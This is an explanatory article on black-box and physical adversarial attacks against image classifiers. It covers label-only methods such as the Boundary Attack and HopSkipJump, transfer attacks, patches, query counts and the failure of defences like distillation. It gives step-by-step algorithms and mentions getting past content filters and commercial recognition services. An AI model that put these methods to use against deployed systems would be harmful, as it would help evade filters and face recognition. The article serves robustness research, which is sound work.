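# Black-Box and Physical Adversarial Attacks: Label-Only Queries, Transfer and Adversarial Patches

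## What an attacker can do without seeing inside a model

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of a camera, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The attack is easiest with a complete copy of the model. Companies that run face recognition, content filters or driver assistance seldom share one, so an outsider has three options. They can send images to the system and observe its outputs, build the attack on another model and hope it also works on the target, or put a printed pattern in front of the system's camera.

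### From a panda to a gibbon

Image classifiers and object detectors both appear often in this research. An image classifier assigns a whole picture to one of a fixed list of categories, usually with a confidence score that indicates how certain the prediction is. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, gives the example of ResNet-50, a popular classifier with 1,000 categories. An object detector must classify and locate every object in the picture at once, according to *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on defending detectors. It normally reports each object as a labelled box.

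Training adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss, a score that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each number in the calculation rose slightly. Developers use it to adjust the parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker can keep the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises.

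Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to a photograph of a panda. They computed

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, J the loss and ε a small constant, and added η to the picture. The gradient settles only whether each pixel value should go up or down; all of them then move at once, by the same amount. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest change that would work. The change was tiny all the same: ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, the classifier under attack, had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the new version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples*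 (2018), though a person cannot tell the two apart. The second picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose that a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a step of 0.007 raises the total by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because its changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave enough like one for small changes to add up in this way.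 An attacker therefore wants to know which way to move each pixel value, and attackers without the model's parameters have to get that information some other way.

### Measuring the change

Researchers mostly measure the distance between two images in one of two ways. If δ is the list of differences between their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

L∞ distance = max |δᵢ|, and L2 distance = √(Σ δᵢ²).

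L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two can rank the same pair of edits in opposite order. Turning one black pixel white gives an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum, and an L2 distance of 1.7. Shifting every value in a 224-by-224 photograph by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 12.

A perturbation budget is the largest change that a study allows an attack to make. Some studies fix the budget and count how often the attack works within it, while others measure the smallest change that makes the attack work. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred attacks, follows common practice and uses a fixed L∞ budget of 16/255. This lets each colour value change by up to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a mid-grey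 value of 128 can end up anywhere from 112 to 144. Under a budget of 8/255, it stays between 120 and 136.

Studies have found very different rates at which people notice such changes. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people ten bird photographs each, in one clean and four altered versions, and asked whether each version had been tampered with. People did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but caught most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used a mix of 25 clean and 25 altered images and found far lower rates, with participants identifying 27% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

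Part of that gap may exist because people had a clean copy to compare with the bird photographs. When *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested people on pairs of original and altered portraits, they were right 88% of the time at 16/255 and 61% at 8/255, and could not tell the pictures apart at 4/255. Even at the same budget, how visible a change is also depends on its pattern. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all altered at 16/255, and asked for the 20 that looked most altered. People chose 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

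The evidence suggests that a perturbation of 8/255 is small but not invisible, and that one of 16/255 is often visible to someone looking for it. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a similar result for its own images at 8/255. They score 0.067 on LPIPS, a measure meant to track perceived difference, compared with 0.006 for a near-lossless re-save as a JPEG and 0.074 for trimming two pixels and resizing. All the viewers in these tests knew they were looking for alterations, unlike someone scrolling past a picture.

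### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute the gradient exactly, as in the panda example. Few outsiders have this access, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that it is still studied because it tests a system against the worst-case attacker.

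Black-box access means the attacker sees at most a model's outputs, never its parameters or gradients. The amount of information in those outputs varies widely. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker sees.

Some systems return a confidence score for every category. An attack that uses these scores is called a score-based attack, and it can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the image. The attacker raises one pixel value slightly, sends the image again and checks whether the score for "panda" has changed, for example from 57.7% to 57.6%. Each image sent and the answer returned count as one query. Testing every value in a 224-by-224 color photograph this way would take about 150,000 queries, so practical attacks use methods that need fewer. Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely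 categories, which gives the attacker less information.

Other systems return only the final label. A face-recognition product, for example, may report only "match" or "no match". An attack that needs only this label is called a decision-based, label-only or hard-label attack. A small change to one pixel nearly always leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's answer changes from one label to another. The Boundary Attack, the earliest decision-based attack, searches near this boundary.

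Researchers disagree about which of these cases is realistic. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argues that attackers usually get only labels, because real applications rarely expose scores. Suya and colleagues think an attacker on a commercial service is most likely to get a handful of top scores, and complain that only one of their 164 attacks was designed for that case. Both views can be right because they apply to different products. A cloud service that labels photographs sells its scores to customers, but someone attacking a car can see only whether it brakes.

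Attackers with the least access cannot query the target at all, so they rely on a transfer attack. They build the adversarial example on a surrogate model, to which they have full access, and then use it against the target. They can still have a great deal of indirect information about the target if the surrogate was trained on the same public photographs. For this reason, Suya and colleagues also grade attacks by how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's.

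Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" differently. Vassilev and colleagues count query attacks as black-box and reserve "gray-box" for attacks with partial inside knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) classifies query attacks as gray-box and reserves "black-box" for transfer attacks. A claim about "black-box attacks" can therefore refer to quite different attackers, so it helps to check which definition a study uses.

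### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer the attacker chose. The panda attack was untargeted because it pushed the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon", the label the model gave. Targeted attacks generally take more work. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues allowed 10 rounds of adjustment for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones.

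The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion of success. For an untargeted attack on a classifier f, with a set A of altered images and correct labels yᵢ, it is

(1/|A|) Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The formula has a trap in it. A classifier that mislabels a quarter of ordinary photographs would give an attacker a success rate of 25% for doing nothing, so studies normally start from images that the model gets right. The criterion also gets looser as the outputs get richer. A multimodal model, a language model that also takes images as input, answers in sentences, and somebody has to decide which sentences count as wrong.

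For object detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss an object that is there, from appearing attacks, which make it report one that is not. On a road, a hiding attack might remove a stop sign from the detector's output, and an appearing attack might add a stop sign where there is only a poster. A detector evaluates many overlapping boxes at different scales, which makes hiding harder because the attack has to work on every box that contains the object.

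### Patches, cameras and a common confusion

The panda attack edits the exact numbers that the model receives, which an attacker on the street cannot do. In *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) distinguish digital attacks, which change pixels after the camera has taken the picture, from physical attacks, which change the scene beforehand. A faint pattern spread over a whole scene is poorly suited to physical attacks because cameras do not capture it clearly.

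An adversarial patch makes the opposite trade. It is a visible pattern confined to one area, which the attacker prints and places in the scene. In symbols, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where p is the pattern, m is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask a pixel may go from black to white, so an L∞ budget has no grip on a patch, and studies limit its area instead. Anyone can see it. If it escapes suspicion, it does so by passing for something ordinary, such as a cartoon sticker or a pair of glasses.

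In a physical attack, the attacker usually controls only the printed pattern and where it is placed. There are exceptions, such as attacks that put a transparent film over the lens. Distance, angle, weather, light, the lens and the camera's processing all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. Attack designers try to account for these changes by optimising the pattern over many simulated views, but they still have to guess at the target camera's properties. Researchers therefore distinguish digital evaluation, which tests an attack by editing image files, from physical evaluation, which tests it by photographing a real object.

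A physical attack can be white-box or black-box. "Physical" describes how the pattern reaches the model, while "black-box" describes what the attacker knew when designing it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss physical attacks under the white-box heading. Five of the nine attacks on traffic-sign recognition that Wei and colleagues list relied on white-box access, including a well-known attack with black and white stickers on road signs. An attack on a stranger's car needs a pattern that survives the camera and that someone can find without the model's parameters. A printed trial of a white-box attack can establish only that the pattern survives the camera.

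Even if an attack fools the model in a car, the rest of the car may prevent harm. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that research usually tests a model in isolation, although in practice it is a small component of a larger system with other defences. No single kind of study tests every step from a model's output to harm in the world, and the table shows which steps each kind covers.

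| Kind of study | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only experiments | Query a model and use only its final answer | Is a bare label enough to build an attack? |
| Mathematics and query benchmarks | Work out what each answer reveals, and count queries | How few queries will do? |
| Query-cost measurements | Count the queries likely to alert the target's operator | Would the attacker get caught first? |
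| Transfer tests | Build on a surrogate, then try another model | Does the attack work on a model that the attacker never opened? |
| Simulation | Insert patches into image files or virtual scenes | Can a patch work under the conditions modelled? |
| Proofs | Derive a guarantee for a defence | Could any patch of a given size change this answer? |
| Printed trials | Photograph real prints under controlled conditions | Does the pattern survive printer and camera? |
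| Road tests | Drive production cars past real objects | Does the whole system go wrong? |
| Reports from use | Collect incidents outside the laboratory | Do attackers do this, and by what means? |

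## The Boundary Attack and experiments that use only the predicted label

The Boundary Attack manages with only the predicted label by working in the opposite direction from the panda attack. To attack a photograph of a cat, it starts with an image that the model already labels as something else, which may look nothing like the cat, and moves it step by step towards the cat photograph while the label stays wrong. Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge posted the attack in December 2017, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Earlier label-only methods worked on simple models or simple pictures, and this was the first to work well on deep networks and ordinary photographs.

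### The algorithm

Let d be the L2 distance between the original photograph and the attacker's current image. The attack then runs as follows.

1. The attacker finds a starting image that the model gets wrong. For an untargeted attack, random noise will do. If the model happens to give the noise the original's label, the attacker draws new noise. For a targeted attack, the attacker starts with a photograph of the target category.
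2. The attacker takes a random step sideways. This means drawing a random number for every pixel value, scaling the whole set to a length of δ · d, adding it to the current image, and projecting the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original. The image has changed but is no closer to the original.
3. The attacker takes a small step straight towards the original, which reduces the distance from d to (1 − ε) · d.
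4. The attacker queries the model. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces the old one. If the correct label has come back, the attacker discards the new image and draws another sideways step.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the image stops getting closer to the original. When an attacker is trying to get past a content filter, every discarded image is also a query that the filter has flagged as bad content.

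Because the attack needs only a yes or no after each move, the attacker can choose almost any definition of success, such as a particular wrong label or the absence of the right label from the model's top five. In one targeted attack, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture was clearly a cat to a human, with no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

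### How the step sizes adjust

The attack adjusts both the sideways step δ and the inward step ε as it runs. The rule for δ relies on a smooth boundary looking flat from close up. If the current image lies on a flat boundary, the attacker is equally likely to draw a random direction or its exact opposite, and when one leads to the wrong-label side, the other leads to the correct-label side. About half of all sideways moves should therefore keep the label wrong.

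If far fewer than half of the sideways moves succeed, the step is long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens δ. If about half or more succeed, the attacker can lengthen it. To apply this rule, the attacker tests the sideways move by itself, and tests again after the inward step only if the label is still wrong, so one attempt can take two queries. The attacker adjusts the inward step ε in a similar way, shortening it when too few inward moves succeed and lengthening it when many do.

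There is some evidence that boundaries are smooth enough for this to work. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance from test images to the boundary along a series of directions, ordered from the nearest boundary point outwards, and found that this distance rose smoothly from one direction to the next.

Foolbox, a Python toolbox that contains the authors' own implementation, starts both step sizes at 1% of the current distance and multiplies or divides them by 1.5 to adjust them. The attack stops when ε falls below 0.00001%, which would take 29 reductions in a row.

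### Why the attack needs so many queries

If every inward step were 1%, the attack would be cheap. After n accepted steps the distance is (1 − ε)ⁿ times what it was at the start, so shrinking it 100-fold takes

n = ln 100 / −ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 458

accepted steps. If the model's answer allows one attempt in five, that is about 2,300 attempts. The number rises in proportion as the inward step gets smaller.

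| Inward step | Accepted steps for a 100-fold reduction | Attempts if one in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 23,000 |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.001% | 460,000 | 2,300,000 |

The inward step has to shrink because it uses up the room that the sideways step has gained, and a sideways step in a random direction gains very little. In a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a random step is spread over all 150,528 values, so typically only about 1/388 of its length (388 is the square root of 150,528) points in the one direction that leads deeper into the wrong-label region. If the boundary is flat and crosses the line to the original at 45 degrees, a sideways step of 1% makes room for an inward step of roughly 0.0026%. An inward step of 1% would bring back the correct label practically every time. Inward steps of 1% are possible only while the image is still well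 inside the wrong-label region, as random noise often is at the start.

As the image approaches the boundary point nearest the original, the boundary around the image also becomes perpendicular to the line between the image and the original. A step towards the original then leads directly out of the wrong-label region, and sideways steps gain almost nothing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge observed that ε, the size of the step towards the original, usually had to shrink as the image got closer, and they treat the attack as finished when ε reaches zero.

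### Comparisons with attacks that use the gradient

The main experiment measured how close to the original image the attack could get, compared with attacks that use the gradient. It used images from three standard datasets: 1,000 from MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), 1,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories) and 250 from ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories).

The Boundary Attack was compared with three attacks that have full access to the model. The first was the fast gradient method, which produced the panda image, combined with a search for the smallest step that fools the model. The second, DeepFool, treats the model as linear, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats. The third, the Carlini and Wagner attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses the gradient over thousands of rounds to make the change as small as possible.

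*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* gives the results as median squared differences. Taking the square root and converting to the usual scale of 0 to 255 gives the typical change to each pixel value, in brightness levels:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool | 17 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
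| Carlini and Wagner | 12 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Boundary Attack | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The Boundary Attack ranked first on CIFAR-10 and second everywhere else, although it used only predicted labels. In targeted attacks, its changes were 5% to 32% larger than those of the Carlini and Wagner attack on the three models tested. Ten runs on the same image ended in one of two places, at similar distances from the original, so the random starting point made little difference.

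These figures are better evidence of where the boundary lies than of what an attacker could send. Saving an image in an ordinary format rounds every value to a whole brightness level, which would erase most changes of a tenth of a level. But the results do show that labels alone contain enough information to find a nearly minimal adversarial example, if the attacker can make enough queries.

The team counted how many forward and backward passes each attack needed on 20 images with the ResNet-50 model. A forward pass runs the model once, which corresponds to one query. A backward pass computes a gradient and requires access to the parameters. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million forward passes per image and no backward passes. At ten queries a second, attacking one image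 would take 33 hours.

An attacker who wants only an image that looks unaltered can stop much earlier, because the attack removes most of the distance early in the run. Even so, the attack is slow on large photographs. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a random target label, and counted a success when the L2 distance fell to 25.89 or less. This limit is not strict, since it is equivalent to changing every value by about 13 brightness levels. The attack succeeded on 3% of the images within 1,000 queries, 17% within 5,000 and 33% within 15,000.

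Brunner and colleagues attribute the Boundary Attack's high query count to how it picks its sideways steps. It changes every pixel independently, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so much of the search goes into grainy patterns that many defences filter out. Later methods such as HopSkipJump use better search directions and need far fewer queries.

The number of queries also depends on when the software stops the attack. Foolbox now stops after 25,000 steps by default. An earlier version stopped by default after 5,000 rounds of up to 25 trials each, or at most 125,000 trials, according to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*. On ImageNet, either default may end the attack long before it has found its smallest change, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

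### The trial on Clarifai

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge also tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition online. One identified over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. The team had no access to the parameters or the training data. Clarifai returned confidence scores with the names it reported, but the team gave the attack only the top name. They picked photographs that showed the logo or face clearly and that Clarifai identified correctly, then cropped them and shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels. The attack succeeded if Clarifai reported a different name or none at all.

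The commercial models were harder to fool than the research models. For a few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, the attack found changes about as small as those on ImageNet. Most of the others needed a mean squared change of between 0.001 and 0.01, or typically 8 to 25 brightness levels per value. The team describes the noise as slightly noticeable in some pictures and considers most of the altered images close to indistinguishable from the originals. That may be generous, since viewers in other experiments often noticed changes of 8 levels when looking for them.

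The trial showed that an outsider could use the attack on a commercial product that was on sale at the time. It cannot show how often the attack would work, because the team chose a small number of images, displayed five for each model, and reported neither a success rate nor a query count. It also doesn't explain why Clarifai's models resisted the attack better. Their boundaries may have been smoother, or the attack may have stopped too early.

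### Defences that hide the gradient

The label-only approach has been at least as useful for testing defences as for attacking products. Many defences make a model hard to attack using gradients without moving its decision boundary very far. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) calls this gradient masking. The model has no useful gradient, but adversarial examples still exist and can be found by other means.

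Defensive distillation is the best-known case. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes. A classifier ends with a function called the softmax, which turns its raw outputs z into confidence scores:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the scores more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its scores for every training image. The developer then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce those scores at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before deploying the second network.

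In its first tests, the defense by Papernot and colleagues cut the success rate of a gradient attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It shrank the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the panda attack fails on distilled networks. A network trained at temperature 100 needs raw outputs about 100 times larger to produce the same scores. In their test, the average size of the raw outputs was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the scores become extreme. If the raw outputs for two categories differ by 5, the less likely one gets a score of about 0.7%. If they differ by 500, it gets about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds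 to zero. The panda attack changes the picture according to the gradient's sign, which is then zero too, so the picture stays the same.

Carlini and Wagner divided the raw outputs by 100 before computing the gradient, made two other small changes to the attack, and got their chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images. The same modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network. The fast gradient attack still failed after the division, and they could not explain why. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they later reached 100% with stronger attacks and found that raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made no difference to how much they had to change an image.

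To break the defence in this way, the two researchers had to see inside the model and work out what had gone wrong. A label-only attack requires neither step. Multiplying all the raw outputs by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the label and the boundary stay the same. But distillation also retrains the network, which might have moved the boundary, and only an experiment could determine whether it had.

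Brendel, Rauber and Bethge ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It succeeded on both, while the fast gradient attack failed. Compared with undistilled networks, the typical change per value rose from 15.3 to 16.5 brightness levels on MNIST and from 0.60 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase is about 50%, so distillation may have moved the decision boundary slightly further from the images. Carlini and Wagner's attack also needed larger changes on distilled CIFAR-10 networks, with an average L2 distance of 0.60 instead of 0.33. But a change of less than one brightness level is far too small to see, so distillation gave much less protection than claimed.

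An attacker with full access can always ignore the gradient and use the labels, so full access should never make an attack less successful. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack is probably failing for some avoidable reason. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives an example from adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial examples to the training data. One model had trained on examples with changes of up to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 1. Changes of 0.3 fooled it 10% of the time when the attackers computed them from its own gradient, but 39% of the time when they used a substitute that had learned from the model's labels. Training on changes of 0.3 did protect a model against both attacks, which each succeeded about 1% of the time.

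Gradient masking turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR conference where the Boundary Attack appeared. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random, or unusably large or small. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially. They list five warning signs of gradient masking, including a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe a competition built on a similar idea, in which attackers faced a wide range of defences and saw only each model's final decision.

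Surviving a label-only attack does not prove that a defence works. The attack may have run out of queries, and a defence that adds randomness can disrupt it, because the same image may get a different label each time and the attacker may keep a bad move by chance. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* suggests that label-only attacks could cope well with randomness, but distillation was the only defence in its experiments. The other warning signs can miss problems too. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, even though a defence can show none of them and still seem strong because its gradient is hidden.

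## Mathematics and benchmarks of attacks that need fewer queries

The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, partly because it made little use of the sideways steps that failed. Failed steps are also informative, because if one direction leads back to the correct label, the opposite direction probably does not. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful steps to estimate which way the boundary faces.

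### Estimating a direction from yes/no answers

Let S(x) be the highest score the model gives to any wrong label, minus its score for the correct label. S is positive where the model is wrong, negative where it is right, and zero on the decision boundary. At the boundary, the gradient ∇S is perpendicular to it and points into the wrong-label region. The attacker wants to move in this direction to make room for a step back towards the original input.

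A label-only attacker cannot see S but can see its sign. Let φ(x) be +1 if the model gives a wrong label and −1 if it gives the correct one. Suppose that the current image x lies exactly on the boundary, and that the attacker adds a short probe δu, where u is a random direction of length 1. Over a short distance S is nearly linear, so

S(x + δu) ≈ S(x) + δ(∇S · u) = δ(∇S · u),

because S(x) is zero. The label therefore reveals whether u points towards the wrong-label side. The attacker sends B such probes and computes

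estimate = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b.

The attack reverses the probe vectors that get the correct label, then averages them with the unchanged vectors that get a wrong label. Every vector in the average therefore points at least slightly towards the wrong-label side. Their components along ∇S add up, while the perpendicular components point in different directions and mostly cancel.

This works only at the boundary. If the image is slightly too far inside the wrong-label region, nearly all the short probes get a wrong label and the average is mostly noise. HopSkipJump reduces this noise by subtracting the mean answer from each answer before averaging.

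### The loop and its two theorems

Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps.

1. The attacker runs a binary search between the current image and the original, halving the gap until the image lies almost on the boundary, on the wrong-label side. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, the recommended precision takes about 26 queries.
2. The attacker estimates the gradient direction. Round t uses 100√t probes, so later estimates are more accurate.
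3. The attacker moves the image in the estimated direction, starting with a step of 1/√t times the distance to the original and halving it until the label is wrong. The next round starts from there.

At these settings, 1,000 queries pay for about five rounds.

The recommended probe length is the distance to the original divided by the number of pixel values, which is extremely short. For an image at an L2 distance of 10 from the original, a probe changes a typical value by less than a millionth of the brightness range. An ordinary 8-bit image file would round nearly all of that away, so the probes would all get the same answer. If a service accepts only such files, the attacker has to use longer probes, for which the linear approximation is worse.

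Chen and colleagues prove two main results about the method. Theorem 1 concerns an idealised attacker who has the true gradient of a two-category classifier. It assumes that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate, and that the gradient never vanishes on the boundary. If the step in round t is t^(−q) times the distance to the original, with q between 1/4 and 1/2, then

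1 − cos(angle between ∇S and the line from the original to the image) ≤ c / t^(1/2 − q)

for some constant c. The line from the original ends up meeting the boundary at a right angle, as it must at the nearest boundary point. It can also do so at other points, so the attack may settle on an image that is not the closest. The guarantee is slow as well. Even with q close to 1/4, halving the bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. The published algorithm uses q = 1/2, just outside the range, where the bound no longer shrinks at all.

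Theorem 2 covers the estimate itself. If the image is exactly on the boundary and the gradient changes at a rate of at most L nearby, the average estimate has a cosine with the true gradient of at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²),

where d is the number of pixel values. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. As the probes get shorter the bound approaches 1, so the method has no built-in tendency to point the wrong way. But the theorem is about the average over endlessly many probes, and an attacker with 100 probes can be a long way from it.

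The experiments were more encouraging than the theorems. On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 model, the median L2 distances were:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9 | 9.8 | 87.5 | 72.0 |
| 5,000 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 82.9 | 38.8 |
| 20,000 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 40.9 | 11.0 |

A distance of 9.8 corresponds to about 6 brightness levels per value, and 2.3 to about 1.5. In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks still needed many queries, with a median distance of 11.0 even after 20,000. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses the gradient, averaged 0.96.

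### Why large images are harder

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out how good an estimate from a limited number of probes is. They assume the probes are at right angles to one another, which is very nearly true of random directions in a space with many dimensions.

In d dimensions, a random direction of length 1 has a component along the true gradient of average size √(2/(πd)). The labels tell the attacker which probes to reverse, so all B components end up with the same sign and add up to B√(2/(πd)). The sum of B perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √B. Dividing one by the other gives

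expected cosine ≈ √(2B/(πd)).

The exact formula uses gamma functions, but its result differs negligibly for images. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has d = 150,528, so 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.02, which means the estimate is nearly 89 degrees from the true direction.

Because of the square root, doubling the cosine takes four times as many probes. A cosine of 0.1 would take about 2,400 probes. Even 150,528 perpendicular probes, one for every dimension, would reach a cosine of only 0.80, because the labels reveal only the sign of each component.

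*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead draws the probes from a smaller subspace with n dimensions. The expected cosine becomes roughly ρ√(2B/(πn)), where ρ is the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace, as a fraction of its full length. Noise drawn on a 56-by-56 grid and then enlarged has 16 times fewer dimensions than the full photograph, which raises the square root fourfold, from 0.02 to 0.08. In a randomly chosen subspace of this size, ρ would be about 1/4, which would cancel the gain.

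The method therefore depends on guessing where the gradient lies. QEBA tries three kinds of subspace, which *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, lists as spatial (enlarged coarse noise), frequency (smooth wave patterns) and intrinsic-component (patterns that recur in the gradients of other models). Li, Xu and colleagues calculate that the cosine rises to about 0.06.

A smaller space can also leave out the best adversarial examples. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) tested its attack on ImageNet photographs with different restrictions. After 1,000 queries, the mean L2 distance was 17.2 with no restriction, 15.4 with half of the wave patterns that make up the whole image, and 21.2 with a quarter of them. Keeping a quarter gave 9.9 when the image was split into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as in JPEG compression, so the kind of subspace mattered more than its size.

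### The same ideas in watermarking

Maho and colleagues point out that research on digital watermarks, in work going back to 1997, already used binary search to the boundary, gradient estimates at a boundary point and dimension reduction. A watermark is a secret, invisible mark in an image, and a detector reports only whether the mark is there. Someone who can query the detector but not inspect it can submit altered copies of the image until the mark is no longer detected, which is a label-only attack on a two-class classifier. Maho and colleagues describe HopSkipJump as very similar to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack from 2006. I see no reason to think that the weakness is peculiar to neural networks, since any detector that answers unlimited queries reveals its boundary.

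SurFree borrows from a later watermarking attack that used random directions and no gradient estimate. The attacker picks a random direction perpendicular to the line between the original and the current image. The line and this direction define a plane, in which the attacker moves the image along the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. If the boundary crosses the plane in a straight line, the point on it nearest the original lies on this circle, and a binary search finds it. HopSkipJump does not improve the image while it sends probes, whereas SurFree uses those queries to try more directions.

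### What confidence scores add

Score-based attacks need fewer queries than label-only attacks. Maho and colleagues report that early score-based attacks needed several hundred thousand queries per ImageNet photograph, while the best by 2020 needed under 1,000, about a tenth as many as label-only attacks.

ZOO, from 2017, measures how the scores respond to changes in individual pixel values. NES, from 2018, tries random directions over the whole image and averages them, weighted by the scores. Square Attack, from 2020, recolours randomly placed squares and keeps each change that moves the scores towards an error, without estimating a gradient.

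Scores help an attacker more than labels mainly because they change with the input everywhere, while labels change only at the decision boundary. An attacker with scores needs no binary search to reach the boundary and can tell at once whether a large change has helped. Scores also give more accurate gradient estimates, but this explains little of their advantage. With exact scores, the best direction that 100 random probes can supply has a cosine of about √(100/d), or 0.026, with the true gradient, compared with 0.021 from labels.

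### Searching for the nearest boundary

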